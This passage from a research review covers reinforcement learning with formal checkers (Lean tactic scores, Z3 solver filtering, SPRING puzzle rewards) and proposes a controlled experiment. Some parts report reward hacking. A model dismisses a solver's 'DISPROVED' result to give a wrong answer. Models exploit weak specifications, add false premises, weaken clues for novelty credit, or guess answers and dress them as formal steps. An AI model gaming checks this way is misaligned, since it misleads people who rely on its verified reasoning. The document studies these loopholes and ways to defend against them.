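All of these gains are in answers, so they don't show whether a larger share of the model's steps would pass a check after training. Before training their own models, Cao and colleagues formally checked chains of thought from existing models. The tools disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains with right answers and 52.4% in chains with wrong answers. Some of the disproved steps were probably mistranslated, but the small gap suggests that a count of disproved steps would be a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

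An earlier version of the system required an explicit result, such as "proved" or "disproved", after every block of reasoning, which made it worse at mathematics. One problem asked for the smallest cube that is the sum of three consecutive whole numbers, which is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). The model answered 81, which isn't a cube. Its program had returned "DISPROVED", but the model gave reasons to disregard this result. The researchers then let the model calculate directly and reserved formal checks for logical steps, which raised its mathematics scores.

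### Partial credit for a Lean proof

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026), the model writes only Lean, so its steps need no translation. Ordinary reinforcement learning for Lean gives each proof a single reward based on whether Lean accepts it. Kim and Yun add a score for each tactic. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones score −0.1. Training applies each score to the tactic's first token, which usually names the command and so determines the kind of step taken.

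The gains were small. The table shows the share of theorems for which the model STP-Lean found at least one accepted proof in 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains competition problems and ProofNet contains university mathematics.

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Whole-proof reward and tactic scores | 59.2% | 19.0% |
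| The same, with one penalty for all tactics in a failed proof | 58.7% | 18.1% |

Whole-proof rewards alone improved the MiniF2F result by 1.2 points, so the tactic scores added about 1.3 more. In the version shown in the last row, sound and faulty tactics in a failed proof received the same penalty, so training no longer used Lean's checks of individual tactics. On MiniF2F, this version scored only half a point below the full method, and slightly above it with 32 attempts. On ProofNet, the full method led by about a point in both cases. Most of the improvement on MiniF2F therefore seems to come from where in a proof the training signal is applied, not from distinguishing sound steps from faulty ones.

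Answers and verified steps are harder to separate here because the "answer" is a proof, which Lean accepts only if every step is valid. Kim and Yun show that the average tactic score in unfinished proofs kept rising when the model was trained with both rewards, but levelled off when it was trained on tactic scores alone. Rewarding valid steps alone gave the model too little guidance about how to finish a proof.

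### Filtering out trivial solver calls

*Sequent-Prover* filters its training examples to keep a model from sending Z3 only trivial queries. A teacher model attempts each problem several times, and a program sorts the attempts into three groups. Gold attempts have the right answer and at least one substantial query about the problem. Silver attempts have the right answer but weak formal support. The program rejects the rest. The student model first learns to imitate the gold attempts, then to prefer them to the others.

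The smallest student, with 4 billion parameters, went from 85.6% to 97.0% of answers right on a collection of 37 benchmarks. The share of problems it got right in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, only went from 99.1% to 99.5% of answers right, since it had little room to improve.

Its solver calls improved more clearly than its answers. For the largest student, the share of calls that ended in an error fell from 16.9% to 5.5%, and the share that returned `unsat`, the result needed for a proof by refutation, rose from 25.0% to 49.1%. These figures measure whether the formal work is usable, but not whether the translation is faithful.

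The filter itself had little effect on whether answers were right. The researchers trained one student on gold attempts and another on attempts selected without the tests for triviality and use of the problem's facts. On five harder benchmarks, the first student got all four attempts right on 40.9% of problems, and the second on 40.3%. A student trained on final answers with no reasoning did so on only 12.6%. As in the maze results, writing out the work mattered far more than the strictness of the filter. But the second student learned from attempts with right answers and real solver results, which are nothing like the search from another maze. The filter may still be useful to people who want to inspect the formal work.

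### Satisfying the checker without solving the task

Training on a formal checker rewards a model for exploiting loopholes, such as the weak specifications that Tan's models used or the false premise that AlphaVerus's model learned to add. In both cases the checker worked correctly, but the statement or premises it received were flawed.

SPRING has a similar weakness because the model translates the clues, and a mistranslation could make bad steps count as valid. SPRING checks that the translated clues are consistent and lead to one answer, but wrong clues can pass that check too. A model could also earn credit for novelty by weakening a clue, as in "Bob lives in the house with tea or Carol owns the dog". This follows from the clue about Bob and can count as new, even though it doesn't help solve the puzzle. Ali and colleagues do not report that their models did either.

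SPRING's main protection is the heavy weight it gives the answer. If every part of the reward runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer with perfect steps can earn at most 0.60, while a right answer in the correct format earns 0.85 before any credit for its steps. PRoSFI similarly gives its largest rewards only to right answers. Kim and Yun's scores discourage padding, because even a sound tactic counts slightly against the model if the proof fails. Cao and colleagues avoid the incentive by giving no reward for passing a check, though the cube example shows that a model may then ignore the check's result.

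None of these remedies can stop a model from exploiting a loophole that also produces right answers. A model that guesses a puzzle's solution and then writes it out as formal steps would do well under SPRING, and its steps would all be true. Researchers can catch some of these cases by testing the finished model with a checker not used in its training, especially one that requires each step to name its premises and follow from them.

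### An experiment on what validity contributes

In the studies so far, adding a formal checker also changes the format of the reasoning, gives the model more frequent rewards, and sometimes lets it calculate. A decisive experiment would hold these constant and change only whether the rewards give accurate information about the steps.

Researchers could train three copies of one pretrained model with the same problems, format and tools. The first would receive rewards only for its answers. The second would also receive rewards based on a solver's check of each step. The third would receive step rewards just as often, but with the solver's results shuffled among attempts at the same problem that had equally good answers. If the copy with true results gave more right answers than the copy with shuffled ones, rewarding validity itself would have helped. If those two did equally well and both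 beat the first copy, the benefit would come from more frequent rewards.

The test problems should vary in how many deductions they need and how many irrelevant facts they include, because a model can often guess the answer to a short problem. A separate checker should assess the steps, and people should label a sample of them. Training on the true results might improve the steps without improving the answers, which would still be useful to someone who reads the reasoning, but not to someone who wants only the answer. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes, since swapped traces did better than correct ones in most tests of small networks trained from scratch but worse in every test of the pretrained model.
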